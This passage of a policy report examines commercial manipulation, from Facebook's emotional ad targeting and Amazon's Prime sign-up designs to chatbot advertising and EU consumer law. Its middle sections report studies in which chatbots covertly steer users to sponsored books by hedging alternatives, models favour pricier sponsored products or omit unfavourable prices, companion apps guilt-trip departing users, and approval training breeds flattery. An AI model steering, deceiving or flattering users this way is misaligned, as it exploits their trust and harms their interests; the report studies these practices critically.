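Messages between Facebook employees are harder to dismiss. The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted an exchange about how to answer The Australian in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg (Grassley, 2025). Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether the company really couldn't rule out targeting people because they felt insecure or were in a particular mood. The deputy chief privacy officer replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

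The quoted exchange does not explain why they couldn't rule it out. Advertisers may have been able to select moods directly. Or nobody may have built such an option, but the delivery system may have learned from sales which moments suited which ads. In that case, Facebook's statement about the tools it offered could have been accurate without addressing whether ads were timed to people's moods.

Grassley's office later obtained a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24, which examined what emotional triggers led them to share branded content. In the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta's Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), the three senators argue that the study appears to contradict the 2017 denial. Their claim seems too strong, because a study of 1,000 respondents is market research, not a tool for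 aiming ads at individuals. The senators also say that Meta has not questioned the accuracy of the messages. In July 2026, Grassley was still asking the company for a full response, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

These records show that Facebook studied young people's low moments and shared the results with an advertiser. The claim that it sold ads on that basis still rests largely on Wynn-Williams's testimony, and none of the records shows whether such ads increased sales. If the claim is true, this is about as clear a case of improper advantage as there is in advertising, because the firm deliberately timed ads to children's distress.

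The EU has since banned platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) checked whether TikTok complies. They created three pairs of fake accounts, one for a minor and one for an adult with the same interests, and collected 7,095 recommended videos over ten days. Formal ads, which TikTok sells, showed no sign of profiling for the minors. But the law does not count promotional videos by influencers and brands as advertising unless the platform is paid to promote them, and these videos closely matched the minors' interests. The match was five to eight times stronger than for formal ads shown to adults, and strongest when the videos carried no label.

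Three pairs of accounts are a small sample, and showing make-up videos to a girl who likes make-up is different from waiting to show them until she feels ugly. The missing labels matter more, because even defenders of advertising do not defend hidden sponsorship or advertising to small children, and teenagers too may struggle to recognise an unlabelled sales pitch from someone they admire.

### Advertisements matched to personality

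For several years, the dispute over targeting centred on personality. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues published three field experiments on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. In one, a beauty retailer showed either a lively ad or a quiet one to women whose "likes" suggested they were extraverted or introverted. Women who saw the ad that matched their personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy, but the campaign produced only 390 purchases from the roughly 3.1 million women it reached.

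Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the ads at random. Its delivery system shows each ad to the people in its audience who seem most likely to respond, so the women who saw the two ads may have differed in more than personality. Matz and her colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. The 2019 experiments on job ads later confirmed that ads aimed at the same audience can reach very different people. This strengthens the objection but does not prove that nonrandom delivery explains the effect.

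Researchers have not settled how much matching ads to personality improves their results in the field, and laboratory studies of tailored messages have also produced conflicting results. The question matters less commercially than it did, because a delivery system can learn which people buy after which ad without scoring their personalities. Even if the 2017 effect was real, it showed effective selling, since a sociable woman who buys lipstick after seeing a picture of a party has not been misled about the lipstick.

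### What targeted ads do for buyers

The advertising industry defends targeting partly by arguing that it benefits consumers. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, by Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, reviews this argument. Most studies had measured only whether targeted ads get more clicks and sales, which shows what the ads do for sellers.

In *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023) studied what buyers would have found without targeted ads. In two online experiments, the first with nearly 500 people, they collected products from ads that participants had been shown, competing offers from ordinary search results, and products picked at random. Each participant rated products of all three kinds, and the researchers compared prices and sellers.

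Participants found the targeted products more relevant than the random ones. But the targeted products cost roughly 10% more than alternatives found through search, and their sellers were more than twice as likely to have a poor rating from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that grades businesses.

This is evidence against the idea that targeting finds people the best deal. It is weaker evidence of exploitation, because the participants rated products instead of buying them, and anyone who recognises an ad can search for a better price. An ad may also tell someone about a product she would not have looked for. Digital Content Next's *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023) notes that participants were less aware of the advertised sellers, so the ads may have shown them obscure shops or useful new ones. The poor ratings suggest that a fair number were merely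 obscure.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied how much ads reduce the value of a free service. For nine years, Facebook had kept most ads out of the news feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. The researchers offered money to both this group and ordinary users to give up Facebook for a while, and carried out some of the offers so that people had a reason to answer truthfully. If ads were a serious burden, users who saw them should have been willing to accept less money to give up Facebook.

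Among 53,083 users, those who saw ads and those who didn't valued Facebook about equally. In the 2024 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the median value at $31.95 a month and calculated that they could have detected a difference of $3.18. They concluded that the median cost of seeing ads was no more than about 10% of what Facebook was worth to people. Either the ads bothered users very little, or useful ads made up for annoying ones.

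Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, but the size of the experiment and the random assignment make the result hard to dismiss. It supports the defenders' claim that most people give up little by putting up with ads. It is much weaker evidence about exploitation, because the study did not measure what people gained or lost on purchases they made through ads. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* acknowledges this gap. Someone who doesn't know that she overpaid for headphones won't value Facebook any less because of it. A median can also hide large losses among a small share of users.

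### Personalised prices

A firm that can predict how someone will respond to an ad may also be able to predict how she will respond to a price. Suppose four people want an online course that costs nothing to copy, and are willing to pay €20, €30, €40 and €50. The most profitable single price is €30, which brings in €90 from three buyers. Their total benefit is €30, the difference between what the course is worth to them and what they pay.

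Now suppose the firm's data let it separate the two buyers willing to pay more from the other two. It charges the first pair €40 each and the others €20 each, sells to everyone and takes in €120. The buyers' total benefit falls to €20, but one person who was priced out can now take the course and another pays €10 less.

In a field experiment published by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra in 2023, the recruitment site ZipRecruiter offered new business customers randomly chosen prices. The researchers used the results to train a system that set a price for each customer. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19% over the most profitable single price and leave customers as a whole worse off, although more than 60% of them would pay less.

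Charging each customer the price she is expected to accept is, by itself, effective selling, and few people object when a cinema does something similar with student discounts. Whether it is exploitative depends on why the system expects a customer to accept a higher price. A customer who is rich or loves the product can still judge whether it is worth the money. But if the system expects her to pay more because her phone battery is dying and she can't compare prices, or because she has just quarrelled with her spouse, as in Calo's florist example, the firm is taking advantage of her weakness. A pricing system trained on profit would not distinguish between these reasons unless somebody designed it to.

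There is little evidence that shops charge consumers more because of such weaknesses, partly because it is hard to collect. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative had volunteers look up the same groceries at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service. Some prices differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said the differences came from random price tests that used no personal data. The volunteers could see that their prices differed, but not how the system had chosen who got the higher ones.

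### Designs that raise sign-ups

Studies of deceptive design offer better evidence of improper advantage, because researchers can keep an offer the same and change only the screens around it. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz did this in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They told nearly 2,000 American adults that they were about to be enrolled in a data protection plan, free at first and then billed monthly. The plan did not exist, and nobody paid anything.

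One group saw plain buttons to accept or decline, and 11% accepted. A second group saw a mildly deceptive design, which recommended accepting, hid the refusal behind "other options" and asked those who refused to say why. In that group, 26% accepted. A third group also had to go through several screens of information before they could refuse, and 42% accepted.

Raising the plan's price made no significant difference to how many people accepted it. This is stronger evidence of manipulation than the extra sign-ups, because people weighing up the plan should have been less keen on a more expensive one. The aggressive design left people noticeably angrier, while the mild one did not, so a firm that cares about its reputation has reason to prefer mild deception. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild design. In real life, some people who signed up would notice the charge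 and cancel, which the experiment could not measure. Their losses would depend on how easy it was to cancel.

The largest case of this kind concerned Amazon Prime, a membership that renews automatically. According to Fortune (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Amazon of making it hard to buy things without joining Prime and of using checkout buttons that did not clearly show they would also enrol the customer. To cancel, members had to go through several pages of options, a process staff called "Iliad" after Homer's epic about a long war. The FTC also cited internal documents in which employees described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

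Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before telling them Prime's terms. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that Amazon settled on the trial's fourth day and agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. The settlement also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling easier, but Amazon did not admit wrongdoing (Reuters, *Amazon will pay $2.5 billion to Prime subscribers*, 2025). Amazon maintained that it had always followed the law.

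Because Amazon settled, no jury decided whether it had tricked people on purpose. The case is still stronger evidence of improper advantage than anything known about ad targeting, because the alleged method worked by keeping customers from understanding or undoing a purchase. The method did not need AI, but a system that tests thousands of checkout screens and keeps whichever enrols the most people could arrive at similar designs without anyone proposing them.

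The FTC estimated that 35 million people might have joined Prime unwillingly or had trouble leaving. The settlement used a rough measure of loss to decide who should be paid automatically. Customers qualified for up to $51 if they had joined through one of the disputed screens and used Prime's benefits no more than three times in a year. Someone who was misled by the same screen into joining by accident, but then watched Prime's films every evening, did not qualify for the automatic payment.

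## Whether chatbots make commercial influence stronger and harder to notice

A checkout page can hide the button for declining a subscription, but a chatbot can ask a customer why she is hesitating and reply to her doubts. Companies now sell advertising in chatbots on a large scale, and researchers have begun to measure how well chatbots sell products.

### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

OpenAI has gone furthest with chatbot advertising. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). People on the Free plan can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages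 a day.

*Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out OpenAI's rules. Ads must carry a "sponsored" label, sit apart from the answer and not influence it. Advertisers learn only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI shows no ads to users it believes are under 18 and keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics.

OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. The selection runs separately from the system that writes the reply (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*). Software turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a language model reads the chat and suggests candidates. Advertisers can't see those queries, and OpenAI has no plans to report which prompts led to their ads (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level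 Reports For ChatGPT Ads*). This protects users' privacy, and it also means that a company selling a useless supplement wouldn't know what its buyers had been worrying about just before they saw the ad.

Google sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In May, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of two formats. In one, the Gemini model writes the ad to fit the user's question. In the other, a sponsored product can appear inside a list of recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip. Both carry a "Sponsored" label. Since October, Google's privacy policy has also allowed information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts to shape the ads they see in AI Mode (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*).

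Google's separate Gemini app had no ads as of early December, but Google is hiring someone to build them. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describes a listing for an engineering director whose team would develop models that combine clues from several messages to tell when a user might want to buy something. The listing also says that paid content should be safe and clearly distinguishable. After the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about it, Google changed "GeminiApp Ads" in the job title to "GeminiApp Monetization" but did not change the description. A year earlier, Google's head of advertising had said there were no current plans for ads in Gemini.

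Microsoft shows ads in Copilot, and Meta may use conversations with its AI to choose ads elsewhere on its platforms.

There is little public evidence on how well these ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate, but that results after the click were poor. OpenAI cites better results from its partners, one of which found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than through its paid search ads (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). However, OpenAI chose which results to publish, and neither report covers whether customers were happy with their purchases.

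### Why a sponsored answer is harder to separate from advice

A banner ad has its own place on the page, so readers can learn to skip it or install software that blocks it, though many people still fail to recognise online ads. In a chatbot conversation, the model that answers the question can also determine which products are mentioned and how they are described.

If the woman with glasses asks for headphones and an ad for the €90 pair appears in a box below an honest answer, she can ignore the box. If the pair is instead third in a list of five recommendations and labelled as an ad, she has to notice the label and work out what it means for the other four. The assistant might also warn her that a rival pair is tight over glasses without mentioning that the €90 pair is too, and it is hard to see how a label would disclose that omission.

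ChatGPT's ads are close to the box, while Google's formats move towards the list. Google tells advertisers that its new AI Mode ads will include an "independent AI explainer", in which Gemini evaluates information about the product. In the same announcement, it says that in its new shopping ads Gemini will write a custom explainer on why the advertiser's product "may be the right choice". Users may also struggle to tell an evaluation from a sales pitch when the same model writes both.

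Critics expect the separation to weaken. *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on OpenAI's announcement, describes how the labelling of Google's search ads went from a coloured background to a yellow badge to just the word "Ad" in small bold type. The writer thinks ChatGPT's grey box is already barely distinct. John Battelle, who has written about search advertising for decades, notes that OpenAI reserves the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads (Battelle, 2026, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*). But so far, the picture ads that OpenAI announced in October are still labelled and kept separate from the image that the user has asked ChatGPT to make.

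### An experiment with 2,012 readers

The best evidence on what would happen without that separation comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

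Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put the sponsored books at the top of each page. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot showed its suggestions in a row that users could swipe through, with the sponsored book first. For one group, the chatbot used the books' original descriptions. For the others, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, and varied how openly it did so.

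| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

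The chat format made little difference by itself, and the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could easily be chance. The instruction to persuade mattered much more, about equally for all five models. The 61.2% is closer to what a shop could achieve by telling its own assistant which products to push. It is not an estimate of what ChatGPT's ads do now, because those ads, if they work as OpenAI describes, resemble the neutral chatbot more than the persuading one.

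After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero, which accounts for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, but those who did named the right books 80% of the time. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% reported bias.

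The openly persuasive chatbot won about 41 more sponsored choices per 100 people than the 20 expected by chance, and the secretive one won about 21 more. Hiding the aim therefore halved the gain but reduced the number of people who noticed bias by only a third. A shop that cared only about this week's sales would have no reason to be subtle, though one that feared journalists or regulators might accept the lower sales.

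Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded people. Descriptions of sponsored books almost always used superlatives and emotional language, and were 67 words longer on average. The models often tailored the pitch to the reader and occasionally made things up. The strongest predictor of a sponsored choice was how much more often the model attached caveats and warnings to the other books, followed by how flatly it described them. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, and a reader who was already wavering may have led the model to use more of them.

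By one linguistic measure, the chatbots wrote less analytically about the sponsored books than about the others. In the political experiments, by contrast, chatbots persuaded people mostly with facts. There may be fewer facts to cite about a novel than about housing policy, but the result still weakens the defenders' hope that a chatbot built to sell would mostly inform.

### Whether the readers were manipulated

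The participants did not seem to regret their choices. Before learning what the experiment was about, each could keep the chosen book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people who had merely given in to pressure should have been more likely to take the dollar.

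The researchers then told participants which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had used a chatbot designed to persuade, and hardly at all in the search group. About one in seven of the people who had kept a book the chatbot had persuaded them to choose now gave it up.

A defender of commercial influence could argue that the readers got books they wanted, and that most still wanted them once they knew everything. Even those who saw labels and a warning chose sponsored books more than half the time, as adults are entitled to do.

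The defence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average neither better nor worse than the others. In the openly persuasive group, the chatbot attached caveats to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. Nothing about the books could justify that gap. A reader who concluded that the unsponsored books had more wrong with them had a false belief, even if every caveat was true. Noggle would call this manipulation, and so would Klenk, because the chatbot chose its words for their effectiveness. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would agree at least about the groups without labels, in which most people never noticed the influence.

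The labelled group had been warned that the chatbot would promote some products, yet nearly two-thirds scored as failing to identify which. When the researchers revealed the purpose of the study, this group gave up its books at the same rate as the groups that had seen no labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and did not apply it to the advice. That seems plausible, but the debriefing presented the study as one about manipulation, which may also have put people off in a way that a label does not. The experiment also does not prove that labels are useless. The 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant, but with about 400 people in each group, the data are also compatible with a true drop of ten points.

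Process harm is therefore fairly clear, but outcome harm is not. The offer of a dollar was a weak test of outcome harm, because about two-thirds of people took the money whichever system they had used. The offer also came before anyone had read any of the book, and it could not show whether they would have enjoyed another book more. Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, the average loss was probably small. But a real sponsor may pay for attention because its product is worse or more expensive, like the €60 insurance policy on the booking site.

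Persuasion was in some ways easier in the experiment than in a real shop, because participants spent none of their own money and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. It was harder in other ways. Each person used the system once, for a few minutes, and the chatbot had to promote a randomly selected book, whereas a real advertiser would promote a book to people who were likely to want it.

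### What models do when a sponsor's interests conflict with the user's

The chatbots in the bookshop were told to persuade, but operators may not need to give that instruction. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when the company running them would profit from an answer that is worse for the user. In one of their examples, as on the booking site, a sponsored product costs more but is otherwise the same.

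In the version published in April, most models put the company's interests ahead of the user's in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much. GPT-5.1 often interrupted a purchase to bring up sponsored alternatives, and some models left out prices that made the sponsor look bad. The models' behaviour also varied with how well off the user seemed. Developers have since replaced these models, and the study measured what models recommended, not what people bought. But together with the bookshop experiment, the results suggest that a shop could steer its customers without giving its chatbot an instruction as incriminating as "persuade them".

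In Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try to move them towards one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. They gave two versions of the model this hidden goal. They also gave one a list of manipulative tactics to use, and told the other not to invent information or deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards with arguments for one side, without any AI.

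The researchers used another model to search the conversations about policy for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them, and in 8.8% from the version with only a hidden goal. So a hidden goal is enough to produce some manipulation, even when the model is also told to be honest. The extra tactics often made little difference. On policy questions, the version told to use them did so more than three times as often as the other version, but changed people's minds no more.

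The most effective method in the bookshop was to attach caveats to the alternatives and describe them without enthusiasm, which none of the eight tactics clearly covers. An assistant could do this routinely and still score well on a test for false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt.

In the supplement task, the one most like shopping, participants chose between two invented products, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial. The version with only a hidden goal was less likely than the printed cards to strengthen people's existing preferences, and neither version got significantly more people to pay for a trial. In the investment task, both versions did better than the cards at getting people to stake their bonus on the portfolio they had chosen. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States. How well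 a chatbot sells evidently depends a good deal on the product and the customer, so the 61.2% found for free novels can't be assumed to apply to medicines.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found larger effects in a smaller study. They asked 233 people to make decisions about money and about emotional problems with help from an AI system. One group used a neutral system, a second used one with a hidden incentive to push them towards a harmful option, and a third used one with the same incentive and a set of psychological strategies to draw on.

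| The AI system | Moved towards harmful options, money | Moved towards harmful options, emotions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden incentive | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden incentive and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The strategies added nothing, much as in Google DeepMind's policy task. If investigators find no manipulative techniques in the instructions given to a shop's assistant, that is therefore poor evidence that it treats customers fairly, because the goal alone may produce most of the effect. However, the decisions were hypothetical, and people may follow an AI's advice more readily when nothing real depends on it.

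### Chatbots that sell attention

A chatbot can serve its operator without recommending any product. An operator that sells subscriptions gains when users feel unable to leave, and one that sells ads gains whenever users send another message.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, are one example. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular apps. In about two-fifths of them, the chatbot's reply made it harder to leave. It might make the user feel guilty, hint at something they would miss, or write as if it were physically holding them back.

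In experiments with American adults, replies like these raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. This resembles the impulsive viewing in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, except that here the researchers could observe why people stayed. The same replies also made users more likely to say they would abandon the app, and the neediest replies had the strongest effect. A firm that measured only conversation length would keep using these replies, but it might drop them if it measured how many customers remained a year later.

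When a chatbot tries to make a user feel guilty for leaving, the influence is as open as the guilt trip that kept Janice from New York, so people who define manipulation as hidden influence could not call it manipulation. By most other definitions it clearly is, since a program's supposed loneliness is no reason for a person to stay up late.

Flattery is harder to spot because people like it. Training on users' approval helped produce both the flattering GPT-4o update and Meta's bubblier chatbot, with no sponsor involved.

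OpenAI has promised not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. In *Ads are coming to ChatGPT* (Reece, 2026), software developer Manton Reece quotes this promise and doubts that it will be easy to keep, because a company that makes money from ads finds it hard not to seek more of them. The promise matters as much as the one about independent answers, because OpenAI could earn more from ads by changing ChatGPT's answers to keep users talking, even if no advertiser influenced them. Suppose a free user sends 50 messages a week, an ad appears beside one in ten, and each ad earns 2 cents. She brings in 10 cents a week. If a warmer, more admiring tone leads her to send 75 messages, she brings in 15 cents.

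Whether she is worse off depends on what the extra 25 messages did for her. Some people want a friendlier chatbot and get more out of it. But approval and message counts would rise whether or not she benefited, so a company that trains on them can drift towards flattery without breaking any of its promises about ads.

### The argument about trust

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (2026) argues that these practices work because people trust AI systems that seem friendly and supportive, even when those systems pursue goals that conflict with their own. People tell such a system things they would not type into a search box, and they lower their guard as they would with a friend. The operator can then use that trust for covert advertising, political propaganda, surveillance or gentle steering of behaviour.

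The argument fits Greenspan's view that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. A user who has spent months telling a chatbot about her divorce has reason to expect more from it than from a billboard. OpenAI seems to accept something like this, since it says its safeguards keep ads out of conversations in which the user is emotionally vulnerable. Those safeguards affect when an ad appears, but they do not stop a company from using one conversation to choose ads for the next. ChatGPT's ads can draw on past chats unless the user turns this off.

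The argument goes further than the evidence in explaining how chatbots sell, though. The readers in the bookshop had never used their chatbot before, yet it moved most of them towards a sponsored book within minutes, without an existing relationship to exploit. A long relationship might make a sales pitch far more effective, or it might give the user time to notice that the chatbot is always promoting something. Salvi and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their single-session experiment could not test either.

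Users' trust in chatbots may also restrain the companies that run them. Learning about the promotion led people to give up books that a chatbot had recommended, but search engine users hardly reacted. If users generally feel more betrayed by a chatbot than by a list of links, a company has more to lose by being caught promoting products through a chatbot.

That restraint works only if users find out, and the figures companies watch may not show whether there is anything to find. In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is good news if the answers are as independent as the company says. But the readers in every chatbot group, including those a chatbot had secretly steered, were more satisfied with the experience than the people who had used the search engine. A company could therefore see satisfied users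 whether its assistant was honest or had learned to sell without anyone noticing.

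## Which remedies reach commercial manipulation

A company with satisfied users has little reason to check whether its assistant steers them unless someone requires it to. People who see criminals as the main danger would focus on closing their accounts and training models to refuse harmful requests. Critics of commercial AI would change what operators may profit from. Defenders of commercial influence would rely on disclosure and existing consumer law.

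Account bans and request filters target what users do, but a sponsor usually influences the model through the operator. The operator writes the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, and developers generally train models to prioritize it over the user's requests. A request filter won't flag an ordinary question about headphones. If the bias comes from training on sales, there may be no suspicious instruction to detect either.

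These tools can still reach some operators. If a shop rents its model from a developer, the developer can close the shop's account for deceiving buyers. But the developer would first have to notice the deception, and closing the account would mean losing a paying customer. A company that runs its own model has no supplier that could cut off its access.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, whoever is responsible for the manipulation. Franklin and colleagues quote the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, and the final law of 2024 kept its main tests. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to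 a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

Because an effect is enough, the ban could cover a retailer whose chatbot learned a false claim from sales data, though the word "purposefully" makes this less certain. Franklin and colleagues would judge purpose by a system's behaviour. On the account they cite, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and gains from it. A chatbot could meet these conditions even if nobody at the retailer chose the claim.

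They also object that the Act protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. A feed might give a man a taste for conspiracy videos months before this affects any decision he makes, and by then it would be hard to trace the decision back to the feed.

For most commercial cases, significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. A traveller who overpays by €20 for insurance has hardly suffered it. The ban also covers significant harm to a group, so a lawyer could argue that ten million such travellers have suffered significant harm as a group. However, the wording leaves unclear whether small individual losses can be combined to meet this condition.

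The Act covers harm that accumulates, but Krook doubts that it will prevent the damage from confiding in a chatbot for months when each exchange seems insignificant. He also expects little from its requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI. Users can become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial, and there is some evidence that such labels deepen their trust.

### The Digital Fairness Act

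The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, deals more directly with everyday commerce. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it.

Article 10 would forbid traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Digital Services Act already contains similar wording, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law covers. Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface and would not require significant harm.

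The proposal would also ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Influencers would have to mark every paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", which could help with the unlabelled videos that researchers found TikTok recommending to minors.

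The proposal is milder on addictive features. Article 17 covers autoplay and endless scrolling, the features at issue in the Los Angeles verdict, along with engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these off. A more far-reaching change, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, is that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A firm could then break consumer law by manipulating someone into watching for another hour, even if she bought nothing.

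The proposed limits on profiling are narrow. Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

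The knowledge requirement is a serious weakness when software sets the price. A system trained to maximize profit might learn to charge distressed customers more without anyone at the firm finding out. The firm could truthfully say it did not know those customers were vulnerable. A firm that investigated its own system would be in a worse legal position than one that did not.

The proposal also has rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf. These rules could matter a great deal, because an agent that both chooses and buys a product may leave its user no chance to compare prices first. Sibony and colleagues say they have yet to judge how well the proposal would protect consumers in some areas, including AI agents and personalised prices.

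The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread violations. Whether that would deter a firm depends on how likely the fine is. In the insurance example, the booking site earned an extra €1.40 each time it recommended the expensive policy. A site with a turnover of €1 billion that did this 20 million times a year would gain €28 million. The maximum fine would be €60 million, so steering customers to that policy would still be profitable on average unless the chance of that fine in any year exceeded about 47%.

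### Too much law or too little

Technology companies say the proposal duplicates existing law. According to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others had already argued in the public consultation that existing EU rules cover these harms. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objections of CCIA Europe, a technology trade association. CCIA Europe wants the EU to enforce its current rules first, and warns that several authorities would end up policing the same practices. It also says the ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider could block useful reminders to turn on stronger login security.

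The association also objects to the proposed definition of a vulnerable consumer, which would include people whose judgement is impaired by a serious misfortune. It argues that firms would have to monitor users to find out who qualifies. The proposal partly addresses this, because its articles on ads and prices state that traders need not process extra personal data to identify minors or vulnerable people. That protects privacy, but it also makes it easier for a firm to remain unaware that a user is a minor or vulnerable.

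Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, thinks the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission considered turning addictive features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models. She expects the off switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners, and worries that companies will cite them as a defence against charges of manipulation.

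The experiment with voluntary time limits on smartphones supports part of her case, because the limits helped people cut down but most of their use continued. The experiment also gave people a convenient tool, and a company that loses money when people switch a feature off has little reason to design one.

The European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* cites a 2022 study that found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that existing law often forbade such designs, but authorities had to prove they were unfair through complicated legal assessments. A fixed list would make simple cases quicker to prove, but it would help less with a chatbot that words its sales pitch differently for each customer.

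### American powers over unfair or deceptive practices

In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

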